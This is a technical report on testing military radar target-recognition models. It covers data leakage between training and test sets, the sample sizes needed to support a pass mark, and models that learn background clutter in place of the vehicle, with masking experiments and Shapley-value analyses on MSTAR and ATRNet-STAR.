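Because MSTAR's views of a vehicle are only about a degree apart, a random shuffle may put the chip of a T-72 at 41° in the training set and the chip of the same tank at 42° in the test set. The two sets share no items, but Shaya treats such neighbours as near-duplicates and never re-splits the data at random. A model can classify the 42° chip correctly by memorising the 41° chip, without learning anything that would help it recognise a different T-72. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the training set. *Improving Image Data Leakage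 Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an equivalent case in driving video, where one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set.

MSTAR's standard split has a milder version of the problem, even though it isn't random. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that the headings in the training and test sets are almost all identical. Both sets also show the same individual vehicles. A typical test chip therefore has a training counterpart showing the same vehicle at the same heading, from a viewpoint only two degrees steeper. This overlap probably accounts for some of the well-known 99% accuracy on MSTAR.

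The random split of ATRNet-STAR leaks more between the training and test sets than its widely spaced headings suggest. On sandstone, the collectors recorded 40 vehicle types at 12 headings, four depression angles, two radar bands and four polarisations. These combinations account for exactly the 15,360 chips in that scene, so each view in each band exists in four versions that differ only in polarisation. When 70% of the chips are randomly assigned to training, the chance that at least one of a test chip's other three versions is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

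Shaya's network scored 90.8% on this split and 22.8% on new scenes. Leakage can't explain the whole gap, because new scenes are also harder.

In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise types of ship from hydrophone recordings. They split the same recordings into training and test sets once at random and once by vessel, which kept any ship from appearing in both sets. On two established datasets, accuracy was 10 to 48 percentage points higher with the random split. The gap was largest on VTUAD, a dataset of one-second clips, where one network scored 89% with the random split and 42% with the split by vessel.

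The VTUAD figure may overstate the effect of leakage, because that version of the dataset has only five tankers and nine passenger ships, which leaves the network very few to learn from once some are set aside for testing. On Hashemi and colleagues' own dataset, which has 3,175 vessels in the version they used, the random split added 8 to 21 points. That is probably a better estimate of the effect of leakage alone, and it is still enough to make a mediocre recogniser look like a plausible product.

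Medical imaging has the same problem when scans of one patient are in both the training and test sets. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) also tried to detect this leakage by training the model on random labels. Such a model should do no better than chance on the test unless its training data included near-copies of the test images with the same random labels. On one dataset the model scored above chance, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the method needs more work.

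Hashemi and colleagues propose keeping all recordings of a vessel in one set, keeping all background recordings from one day together, and publishing the split. For the brigade's recogniser, this would mean that no individual vehicle or flight contributes chips to both the training and test sets. MSTAR can't supply such a test for all ten types because it has only one vehicle of each type apart from the T-72 and BMP-2. The planners have to ask for several vehicles of every type before the collection starts, because splitting the data afterwards can't add vehicles.

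### How many chips does a pass mark need?

Suppose testers run the recogniser on n chips of T-72s and it misses none. If its true miss rate is p, and the chips are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible miss rate, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Zero misses on 299 chips therefore supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 chips.

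Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether language models produce harmful answers, and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. She calculates that 520 trials without a failure hardly distinguish a true failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Such a result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and a ratio of 1 would mean the result favoured neither rate.

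The brigade's 1% limit applies to each vehicle type, so it needs 299 chips for each of the ten types, or 2,990 in total. If it wants the same assurance separately for dry grass, wet grass and snow, it needs nearly 9,000.

Good models will also often fail a test that allows no misses in 299 chips. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows up to two misses in 628 chips supports the same claim of "below 1%" and raises that recogniser's chance of passing to 39%. The contractor and the buyer should agree on the rule before the test, because a contractor who fails with one miss in 299 will propose a more lenient rule afterwards.

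When a recogniser misses some targets, testers should compare the lower confidence limit, instead of the raw score, with the pass mark. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) confirmed in simulations that the textbook formula for that limit works badly near 100%. For a recogniser that detects 99 of 100 tanks, the formula gives an interval from 97% to 101%. The upper limit is impossible and the lower limit is too optimistic. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Anglin recommends, runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. If the contract requires 95%, this recogniser would pass under the textbook formula but fail under the Wilson interval.

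### When 3,000 chips are worth 59

All these calculations assume that the chips are independent, but a hundred chips of one tank taken on one afternoon are not. If the recogniser can identify that tank, it will probably get most of the chips right, and if the tank has an odd fitting that causes errors, it may miss dozens. Hashemi and colleagues found something similar with ships. The characteristics of the individual vessel predicted whether the network would be right far better than the vessel's distance from the hydrophone did.

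Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If n chips come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the chips are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, every chip counts in full. When ρ is 1, all the chips in a group succeed or fail together, and the group counts as one chip. Take 3,000 chips in 30 groups of 100, with ρ at 0.5. They are worth 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. A clean result on them seemed to support a miss rate below 0.1%, but it really supports only "below about 5%".

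Adding chips from the same groups barely helps. Doubling each group to 200 chips raises the effective number from 59.4 to 59.7, whereas doubling the number of groups raises it to 119. The MSTAR standard test has 3,203 chips but only 14 individual vehicles. If ρ were 0.5, those chips would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and even at 0.1 to only about 135.

Correlations this high occur in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of industrial maintenance questions for language models. About 45 questions come from each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule is close to 0.9. This reduces the effective sample size from several thousand questions to about 130 and raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Correlations between radar chips may differ, so testers have to estimate ρ from their own results.

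They should estimate it from the errors, not from how similar the images look. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows that was as informative as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score, and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. The effective number therefore depends on the question as well as the data. The formula is only an approximation, and Anglin found that intervals for grouped data need a further correction based on the number of groups.

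If a test produces no misses, testers can't use it to estimate how misses cluster. They can use a value of ρ from an earlier version of the model that did make mistakes or, more cautiously, count each group as a single trial. Under the second approach, thirty groups with no misses would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

The army should use this arithmetic to set the collection plan and the requirement together. With ten chips of each tank and ρ at 0.5, supporting the brigade's limit of 1% would take about 165 different T-72s, while a limit of 10% would take 16. If the army can find only 16, it could image the same tanks again on other days and other ground, but it would have to show from the errors that the repeat visits count as new evidence. Otherwise it should write 10% into the requirement and let the commander decide whether that is good enough.

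## How does a model come to recognise the scene instead of the target?

Suppose the army does find 165 different T-72s to image. It parks them all on the tank battalion's training ground and images the ZIL-131 trucks at a depot the following week. The collection has plenty of independent vehicles, but every T-72 chip shows the training ground's grass and every truck chip shows the depot's. A model could score well by telling the two patches of grass apart.

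The grass would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting connection with the target. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using shortcuts, because grass that goes with the right label lowers the loss as well as a turret does. The collectors create the problem, usually by doing something sensible, such as collecting all the data on one type of vehicle before fetching the next.

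### A worked example

A hypothetical model has to tell tanks from trucks, with equal numbers of each, and can use two cues. The vehicle's shape indicates the right answer in 90% of the training chips. The background does so in 98%, because only a few vehicles were imaged at the other type's site. This example assumes that errors in the two cues are independent.

A model that uses only one cue gets its lowest loss by reporting that cue's true reliability as its probability. The average loss is then:

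- shape: −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.10 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.33
- background: −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10

Training therefore favours the background. Using both cues lowers the loss further, to about 0.06. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.2, for the shape and ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, for the background. The background outweighs the shape whenever the two disagree, so the shape affects the model's confidence but never changes its answer.

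At a new site, tanks and trucks stand on the same ground, so the background cue is right only half the time. The shape cue is as accurate as before.

| | Cues agree | Cues disagree | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model reports for its answer | 99.8% | 84% | – |
| Answers correct, original sites | 99.8% | 84% | 98% |
| Answers correct, new site | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The combined model's accuracy falls from 98% to 50% at the new site, no better than guessing between two types. A model that used only the shape would have scored 90% at both sites. The combined model's probabilities also give no warning of the errors, because they average 92% at the new site even though half its answers there are wrong.

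The model here follows whichever cue is more reliable in the collection. If the collectors had mixed the sites until the background indicated the correct target in only 80% of chips, the background's weight would have dropped to 1.4, and the model would have followed the shape.

A real network approaches something like these weights through many small adjustments rather than by calculating them, and it may pick up the background early. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) followed a small network as it trained on MSTAR and found that the clutter's share of influence on its answers rose at first.

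### The network that learned the weather

Most people who have heard of this fault know it from a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network on photographs of woodland, some with hidden tanks and some without. The network correctly classifies every photograph held back for testing, but does no better than guessing on a new batch. Somebody then notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the empty ones on sunny days.

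*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects more than twenty versions of the story and looks for the original. The earliest dated version it found is from an episode of a BBC television series broadcast in November 1991, and it attributes that version to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI. Other people have since recalled hearing the story in 1990, and in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. Dreyfus published it in 1992, in an article with Stuart Dreyfus and in a book of his own, neither of which gives a source. Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the article introduces the story as a "legend", while the book repeats it almost word for word without that qualification.

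The details of the story vary widely. In the Dreyfus version, the photos with tanks were taken in sunshine, while in many later versions they were taken under cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. A 2002 university lecture set the story in the 1991 Gulf War. Ilachinski, who later advised the US military to start with narrow tasks, described it in a 2001 book as recent army work.

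Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, based on work they had done at Philco-Ford for an army agency. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the agency to classify the final reports. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure.

The other is a 2013 email by computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remembered a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. After the talk, he stood up and suggested that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't seem to have claimed that anyone checked this.

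The essay theorises that Fredkin was listening to a presentation of Kanal and Randall's work, and that other people later repeated his suggestion as fact. This is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the suggestion may well have been mistaken, because the Philco-Ford team was already removing overall brightness from its photographs.

Nobody has produced a report of the failure, the photographs or a participant who saw it happen, so the story should be treated as a legend. Li and colleagues mention another popular example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, but the essay points out that its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

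Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a real case from one of his projects. His team wanted to recognise 54 classes of insect and kept the specimens in vials of alcohol, sorted into boxes by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own bubble pattern. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich concluded that people collecting data should always randomise the order, even when they can't say what they are guarding against. His students had worked in the most natural order, as an army would if it imaged all its T-72s before its trucks.

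The essay argues that such failures are real but less common than the legend suggests. Engineers now routinely even out brightness, it notes, and they usually start from networks already trained on huge collections of photographs, which are too varied for any single trick to work. This argument is reasonable for ordinary photographs but weaker for radar. Shaya started from a network trained on photographs and stretched every chip to a common contrast, and the network still did badly on new scenes. Some of that failure has other causes, but a military radar collection usually comes from one team on a few sites, and a single trick can work on a collection that uniform.

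### Why MSTAR's grass predicts the vehicle

The MSTAR dataset is the best-documented case of this in target recognition. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list "background correlation" among its major flaws, because a recogniser can score well even when the target is missing from the image.

Although every vehicle stands on flat grassland, the grass varies in height, density and water content, and Li and colleagues note that all three affect how it reflects radar. Eight of the ten types are represented by a single vehicle. If that vehicle stayed on one patch of ground while the aircraft flew round it, all its chips would show the same grass, and chips of other types would show different grass. Nobody outside the programme can confirm that this happened because, as Shaya points out, the collection details that might explain the correlation between background and vehicle type aren't public.

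Warnings that models can recognise the scene instead of the target are more than twenty years old. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004), in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, compared classification results on MSTAR with results on radar images from the British defence company QinetiQ. Schumacher and Schiller returned to the subject at a radar conference in 2005. According to Shaya, the two papers showed that several recognition methods got high scores by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. The papers also warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions.

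These papers appeared years before deep networks became the field's main method, so the fault can't be unique to deep learning. Any method that compares whole chips can score better by matching the grass in the background. The papers' warnings had little effect on how researchers used MSTAR, which remained the standard test.

### The signal-to-clutter ratio

Li and colleagues measured one of the ways in which the chips differ. For each chip they took the mean pixel value of the target and the mean pixel value of the clutter, and calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels:

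SCR = 20·log₁₀(mean target value / mean clutter value)

A ratio of 6 dB means that the target is on average twice as bright as the ground around it, and 20 dB means ten times as bright. The averages for the ten vehicles were:

| Vehicle | Training chips (dB) | Test chips (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| BTR-70 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| BMP-2 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| BRDM-2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| BTR-60 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 2S1 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
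| T-72 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| T-62 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| ZIL-131 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| D7 | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 16.7 | 17.3 |

The types differ by up to 7.4 dB in the training chips and 7.9 dB in the test chips, but no type's average differs by more than 0.7 dB between the two sets. The order of the types is almost the same in both.

A recogniser ought to separate the T-72 and T-62 tanks by their structure, but it could learn a crude rule from the training chips that labels a chip "T-62" whenever the ratio is above 12.7 dB. Each tank's average ratio falls on the same side of that line in the test chips as in the training chips, so the rule would still work for a typical chip of either tank. It would make some mistakes because individual chips vary around these averages, but a network can combine it with many other cues.

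If the same T-72 is parked on ground that reflects 30% less, its ratio rises by 3.1 dB to about 14.6 dB, and the rule labels it a T-62. The standard test never includes this situation. The ratios match between training and test, so depending on them barely lowers a model's score, and the test doesn't reveal the dependence.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of the background because it also depends on the vehicle. A D7 bulldozer might have a high ratio because it stood on dark grass, or because its large metal surfaces reflect strongly, which would be a legitimate clue to its identity. The table alone can't separate these explanations. However, networks can identify many MSTAR vehicles from chips with the vehicle blanked out, so the ground must provide some of the information they use.

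Li and colleagues then rescaled the clutter in each chip so that its ratio became a random value between 11 and 14 dB, which removed the link between ratio and type. All eight networks they tried lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of test accuracy. One would expect this drop if the networks had been getting some of their score from matching clutter.

### Larger models and clutter texture

Rescaling changes the clutter's brightness but not its texture, which is the arrangement of brighter and darker points within it. Two patches of grass can have the same average brightness and still differ in texture.

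Once the clutter's brightness was no longer informative, its share of influence, by Li and colleagues' measure, fell from 36% to 7% in the smallest network (0.3 million parameters), but only from 50% to 45% in the largest (27.8 million). The researchers conclude that models with many more parameters can also memorise the clutter's texture.

The networks differed in design as well as size, and the largest ones had started from weights trained on photographs. This pretraining probably doesn't explain their use of clutter, since it reduced the largest network's use of clutter compared with training from scratch. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a bigger model will fix the problem by itself. A model with more capacity can learn finer details of both the vehicle and the grass.

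The largest of the eight networks relied most on clutter, but a buyer choosing by test accuracy would have picked it because it also scored highest, at 98.2%.

### Why a held-out test misses the fault

In the tank-and-truck example, the developers might hold back 30% of the chips for testing. Those chips come from the same two sites, so the background indicates the correct vehicle in 98% of them too. The model that follows the background scores 98%, and a model that uses only the shape scores 90%. The test therefore ranks the background model first, although the shape model would be better for any mission at a new site.

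Testing on more chips from the same two sites wouldn't reveal the shortcut. With 10,000 held-out chips, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 97.7% to 98.3%, but that would be a precise estimate of the model's accuracy only at those sites. Hiding the test chips from the developers wouldn't help either, because the model learns the shortcut during training even if nobody has seen the test.

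A careful split can fail in the same way. Keeping all of a vehicle's chips in one set stops a model from passing by memorising individual vehicles. But if all 165 T-72s stood on the same training ground, that ground would appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could still pass by recognising it.

Studying the chips on which the two cues disagree may not reveal the fault. In the example, these make up 11.6% of the held-out set, and the background is right in most of them. If every type had stood only on its own ground, the background would always be right. A model that recognised vehicles perfectly and one that recognised backgrounds perfectly would then give the same answer to every held-out chip, so no analysis of those answers could tell the models apart. Testers would need chips that separate the vehicle from its usual ground, made either by imaging the vehicle somewhere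 else or by blanking out part of the picture.

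## How do testers catch a model that relies on the background?

It makes sense to test with part of each chip blanked out before testing on new scenes, because blanking takes only a few lines of code and imaging the vehicles on new ground requires another flying campaign. Shaya did this with MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, and the same steps work for any recogniser as long as the testers know where the vehicle is in each chip.

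### The procedure

1. Train a network on whole chips and test it in the usual way, to get a reference score.
2. Run a background-only control. Set a square around the vehicle to zero in every chip, train a new network on the result, and test it on chips masked in the same way.
3. Run a target-only control, which keeps the square and sets everything outside it to zero.
4. Run a mask-position-only control. Here the network gets a map of which pixels the background-only mask leaves visible, and no radar data at all. If trucks tend to sit further left in their chips than vans do, a network could tell them apart by the position of the hole. MSTAR centres its vehicles, so this step is unnecessary there.
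5. Test all of these networks on scenes that are absent from the training data.

Testers should compare every score with chance, which is 10% for MSTAR's ten types and 2.5% for ATRNet-STAR's 40.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Background-only score near chance | The network found no usable background cue in this collection |
| Background-only score far above chance | The collection contains a shortcut |
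| Target-only score close to the whole-chip score | The vehicle and the ground next to it are enough for the task |
| Mask-position score well above chance | The vehicle's placement gives away its type |
| On new scenes, target-only beats whole chips | The background is doing harm |
| On new scenes, both scores are equally low | The main fault is something else, such as a change in how the vehicles look |

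A high background-only score doesn't prove that the original network uses the shortcut, because the score comes from a different network that was trained only on backgrounds. The network trained on whole chips might have learned the vehicles and ignored the background. To find out, testers need the new scenes or one of the methods described later.

### Mask size and contrast

The square has to be the same size for every chip. If the masked area followed the vehicle's outline, its shape would reveal the vehicle's shape, and the "background-only" network could score well by recognising that shape instead of using the background.

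Brightness scaling can also make the background reveal which vehicle is present. Suppose the software scales each chip so that its brightest pixels equal 1.0. Grass with a value of 20 becomes 0.10 beside a bulldozer whose brightest points reach 200, and 0.20 beside a scout car whose brightest points reach 100. If the testers black out the vehicles after this scaling, a network can still tell them apart by the brightness of the grass. Something similar may affect the MSTAR images that Li and colleagues used. The official conversion tool maps brightness onto a fixed range, and the average clutter value in their training chips falls from 0.215 for the BTR-70 to 0.084 for the ZSU-23-4.

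Shaya avoided this by using only the visible pixels of each masked chip to set its contrast. This scaling also evens out most differences in overall brightness between patches of ground, so a network that still succeeds on background-only chips is probably using the clutter's texture.

### Results on familiar scenes

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network already trained on photographs. Each experiment ran three times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The scores below are averages over the three runs, with standard deviations of 1.3 points or less.

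| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Mask position only | – | 5.2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background-only score, the mask covered the central 96×96 pixels of a 128×128 chip, leaving a frame only 16 pixels wide that still makes up 44% of the chip's area. With a smaller 64×64 mask, the score was 74.9%, so the useful information isn't confined to the ground right beside the vehicle.

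The background-only network scored 25 times the chance level, even though ATRNet-STAR's collectors worked in several scenes, which might be expected to weaken the link between vehicle and ground. Mask position explains little of this result, since it gave only 5.2%. The whole-chip score is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues got from a ConvNeXt because Shaya limited training to 800 chips per type. All the inputs had the same limit, so the comparison between them is fair.

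The effect also appears without a large pretrained network. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch on MSTAR scored 80.6% on whole chips and 61.8% with the central 96×96 pixels masked. With a 112×112 mask, which leaves a frame eight pixels wide, it still scored 39.9%.

A vehicle's shadow is legitimate evidence of its shape, but a square mask doesn't separate shadow from clutter. At a depression angle of 15°, the shadow can be longer than the vehicle, so its tip may stick out beyond the square. Part of MSTAR's 73.3% could therefore come from shadow, and the dataset has no second scene in which to check this.

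### Results on new scenes

ATRNet-STAR does have other scenes. Shaya used it to repeat the controls on the change of scene described earlier, from sandstone and bare soil to factory, city and woodland, with 77,791 test chips and an 80×80 square.

| Input | Held-out chips, training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
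| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Mask position only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 9.0% |

On the new scenes, the background-only network did barely better than the one that saw only the position of the mask, so what it had learned about the ground helped very little there. Shadow tips are also unlikely to explain the background-only network's 75.6% on the training scenes, because a vehicle's shadow should have helped on the new scenes too.

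A whole chip contains everything in a target-only chip plus this worthless background. If the whole-chip network had ignored the background, it should have scored about as well as the target-only network. It scored eight points lower, so the background was causing errors. For example, a network that has learned to associate a certain rough texture with one type of van may mistake a truck on rough ground in a factory yard for that van. The tank-and-truck model in the previous section failed in the same way.

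Another possibility is that the whole-chip network learned the vehicles in less detail because it could get most answers from the ground. Shaya's results don't separate this from the background at the new site pushing the network towards wrong answers. The background is the cause in both cases, and either would harm a buyer equally.

The eight-point gap looks reliable. The standard deviation of each score is 0.8 points, and the target-only network did better in all three scenes, by about four points in the woodland and eight or nine in the others. However, using different seeds only measures random variation in training, and a different set of vehicles or sites could give a different gap.

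More importantly, the target-only network also failed, falling from 94.7% to 30.8%. Hiding the background recovered only a small part of the loss, so a test team that stopped at "the model relies on the background" would have found a real fault but missed most of the problem. Some background remained inside the 80×80-pixel square, because the median box around a vehicle is 45×45 pixels and covers only about a third of it. Headings may also matter. The city chips cover them in much finer steps than the training scenes do, so most of the city headings were new to the network.

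### Masking during training or only at the test

Earlier studies of MSTAR seem to contradict these results. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole chips and then hid the target, the shadow or the clutter in the test chips (*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, 2020). Shaya summarises a masking study that Heiligers and Huizing published in 2018.

| Study | Training chips | Whole chip | Target only | Shadow only | Background or clutter only |
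|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiligers and Huizing | Masked | 97.6% | 97.2% | 77.0% | – |
| Belloni and colleagues | Whole | 98% | 34% | 16% | 23% |
| Shaya | Masked | 99.1% | 98.5% | – | 73.3% |

Target-only scores of 98.5% and 34% can both be correct because they measure different things. The 98.5% comes from training a network on masked chips, which tests how much information a region contains, and it shows that the vehicle alone is enough to identify it almost every time. The 34% comes from masking chips only at the test, which measures how well an already trained network performs when a region is removed. Belloni and colleagues' network could not reliably identify vehicles without their usual surroundings.

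Some of that network's trouble came from the masks themselves, because a chip that is black apart from a tank is unlike anything in its training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this problem by blacking out small squares in ordinary photographs. A standard convolutional network (the type that slides small filters across an image) became more likely to give answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Hiding even the least relevant parts of a picture quickly changed its answer. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its answers were unrelated to the content.

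Jain and colleagues found two remedies. Retraining the network with half the squares missing at random greatly reduced the effect. The other remedy was to use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as separate patches and can skip the hidden ones. It mostly kept its original answers. Shaya dealt with the problem by masking the training chips too, but testing a network trained that way reveals less about the one a buyer would actually use.

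Belloni and colleagues' results for single vehicles show how hard test-time masking can be to read.

| Vehicle | Whole chip | Target hidden | Target only | Clutter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSU-23-4 | 99% | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| T-72 | 97% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| BTR-70 | 100% | 29% | 6% | 70% |
| ZIL-131 | 97% | 97% | 36% | 97% |

The network recognised the ZSU-23-4 from the vehicle itself. It needed both the target and the clutter to recognise the T-72, and scored 94% on that vehicle with only the shadow hidden. The BTR-70 looks like a clear case of the network relying on the ground.

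Hiding the ZIL-131 truck made no difference, which looks even worse, but Belloni and colleagues suggest the network may answer "ZIL" whenever it is unsure. A network that answered "ZIL" to every masked chip would score 100% on that type without using any clutter. To check, testers should use the confusion matrix for the masked chips to count how many other vehicles the network also called a ZIL.

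Testers can avoid introducing black pixels by replacing the clutter with other clutter. Geng and colleagues did this to MSTAR test chips, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is probably the best direct evidence that networks trained on whole MSTAR chips use the background, though cutting and pasting can leave artificial edges around the vehicle.

The methods testers can use depend on what they have access to. Retraining requires the training data and the training program. A buyer who receives only the finished model has to mask or swap regions of the test images, or collect new images of the vehicles in a different location.

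### Scoring regions with Shapley values

Hiding regions one at a time can give misleading results when the effect of one depends on the others, as with the T-72. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They used it to divide the network's score for the correct vehicle among the target, the clutter and the shadow, taking the score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

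Let v(A) be that score when only the regions in the set A are visible. With n regions in a set N, the Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

where the sum runs over every set A of regions that leaves out i, and |A| is the number of regions in A. The last bracket is what region i adds when it joins the regions already visible. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in A come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount that a region adds when one reveals the regions in every possible order.

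Suppose a network gives these invented scores to a chip:

- nothing visible: 0
- target alone 4, clutter alone 3, shadow alone 1
- target and clutter 9, target and shadow 6, clutter and shadow 5
- all three: 12

Three regions have six orders. Each row below shows what every region adds at its turn.

| Order of revealing | Target adds | Clutter adds | Shadow adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 5 | 3 |
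| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The averages add up to 12, the score for the whole chip. The target accounts for 46% of that score, the clutter for 37.5% and the shadow for 17%. The target and clutter together score 9, which is two more than the sum of their separate scores, and the method divides those two extra points equally between them.

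The clutter shares in the previous section came from this calculation. In A-ConvNet, the smallest of Li and colleagues' eight networks, the target's share was 44.5%, clutter's was 35.9% and the shadow's was 19.6%. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest of the eight and related to the network in Shaya's experiments, clutter's share was 49.7% and the target's was 27.4%. Clutter had a larger share than the target in four of the eight networks, and its share was never below 27%.

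A clutter share of 36% doesn't mean that a network would get 36% more chips wrong without the clutter. Because regions interact, nobody can work out the loss of accuracy from the share. An average over all vehicle types can also hide the worst cases. In A-ConvNet, the target's value was negative for the BTR-70, BMP-2, BRDM-2 and BTR-60, so on average the vehicle's presence lowered the score for the correct answer.

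Li and colleagues filled hidden regions with faint random noise, because a shadow is already so dark that replacing it with black would change little. Their region outlines came from 3D models of the vehicles and don't always match the radar image. A difference of two or three points between networks may therefore mean little, but the gap between A-ConvNet and ConvNeXt-Tiny is harder to dismiss.

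### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by its apparent influence on the network's answer. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, combines the patterns a network detects and gives more weight to those that most affect the score for a class. To make an occlusion map, which is simpler, Belloni and colleagues slid a small black square across chips of the same vehicle type and recorded how often the network was still right at each position.

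Their maps mostly highlighted sensible features, such as the turrets of tanks and the cabin of the D7 bulldozer. For the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70, hiding part of the surroundings hurt recognition more than hiding part of the vehicle. The map for the ZIL-131 showed no important area. This can happen when any one of several parts of an image is enough for the model to reach its answer, because the square hides only one of them at a time.

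Studies that use heat maps on MSTAR have reached conflicting conclusions about whether networks rely on clutter. By Shaya's account, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM and found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten target types. In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) applied those three methods to their own network and concluded that clutter "plays no role".

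Both could be right about their own networks, since training affects how much a network relies on the background. Belloni and colleagues found that a network relied more on the background for several vehicles when it was trained without randomly shifted copies of the training chips. But "no role" is a strong claim to base on heat maps, which are better at showing where influence is concentrated than at proving that a region has none. If the claim were true, the network would also differ from all eight that Li and colleagues measured.

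The choice of heat-map method can also affect how much a model seems to rely on the background. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), applied nine heat-map methods to six radar recognisers at Sandia. They tested the maps by hiding the areas marked as important and checking whether the network's output changed. Deconvolution maps passed this check for only two related networks, while feature ablation maps passed it for all six. One method divided each chip into squares so large that they covered both vehicle and ground, which made the networks seem less focused on the vehicle than they did in other maps.

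Bauer and colleagues also cite research in which some heat maps stayed the same when the network's parameters were changed, so those maps can't be evidence of what the network learned. Bauer and colleagues warn that correctly classified and misclassified images can have similar maps, so a bright patch on the turret doesn't guarantee that the network has learned to recognise the turret. Heat maps are useful for suggesting what to test next. A tester who sees a bright patch on the grass should follow up by masking the grass or trying a new scene.

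### Checks on optical and infrared images

Published tests that control for the background are harder to find for cameras and thermal sensors. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested nine general image-and-text models on photographs of 18 military vehicle types, with five kinds of artificial obstruction. This measures how well a model classifies partly hidden pictures, but it doesn't test the vehicle and its surroundings separately.

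Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried to automate the search for problematic surroundings. They argue that heat maps require somebody to inspect large numbers of them by hand, so they used a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images with similar content. They subtracted the average list for each vehicle class, which should leave mainly the surroundings, and grouped what remained. Another model then described each group in five words.

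The method worked fairly well on photographs of dogs. When the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur and black bars, it sorted the damaged pictures into three groups that largely matched the kinds of damage. On 289 vehicle images from three videos filmed in Ukraine, the groups mostly followed the videos. The classifier scored 81% and 88% on two of the videos and 45% on the third, and the method put nearly all the images from the third into one group. The five-word description of that group omitted the obvious problem, poor picture quality.

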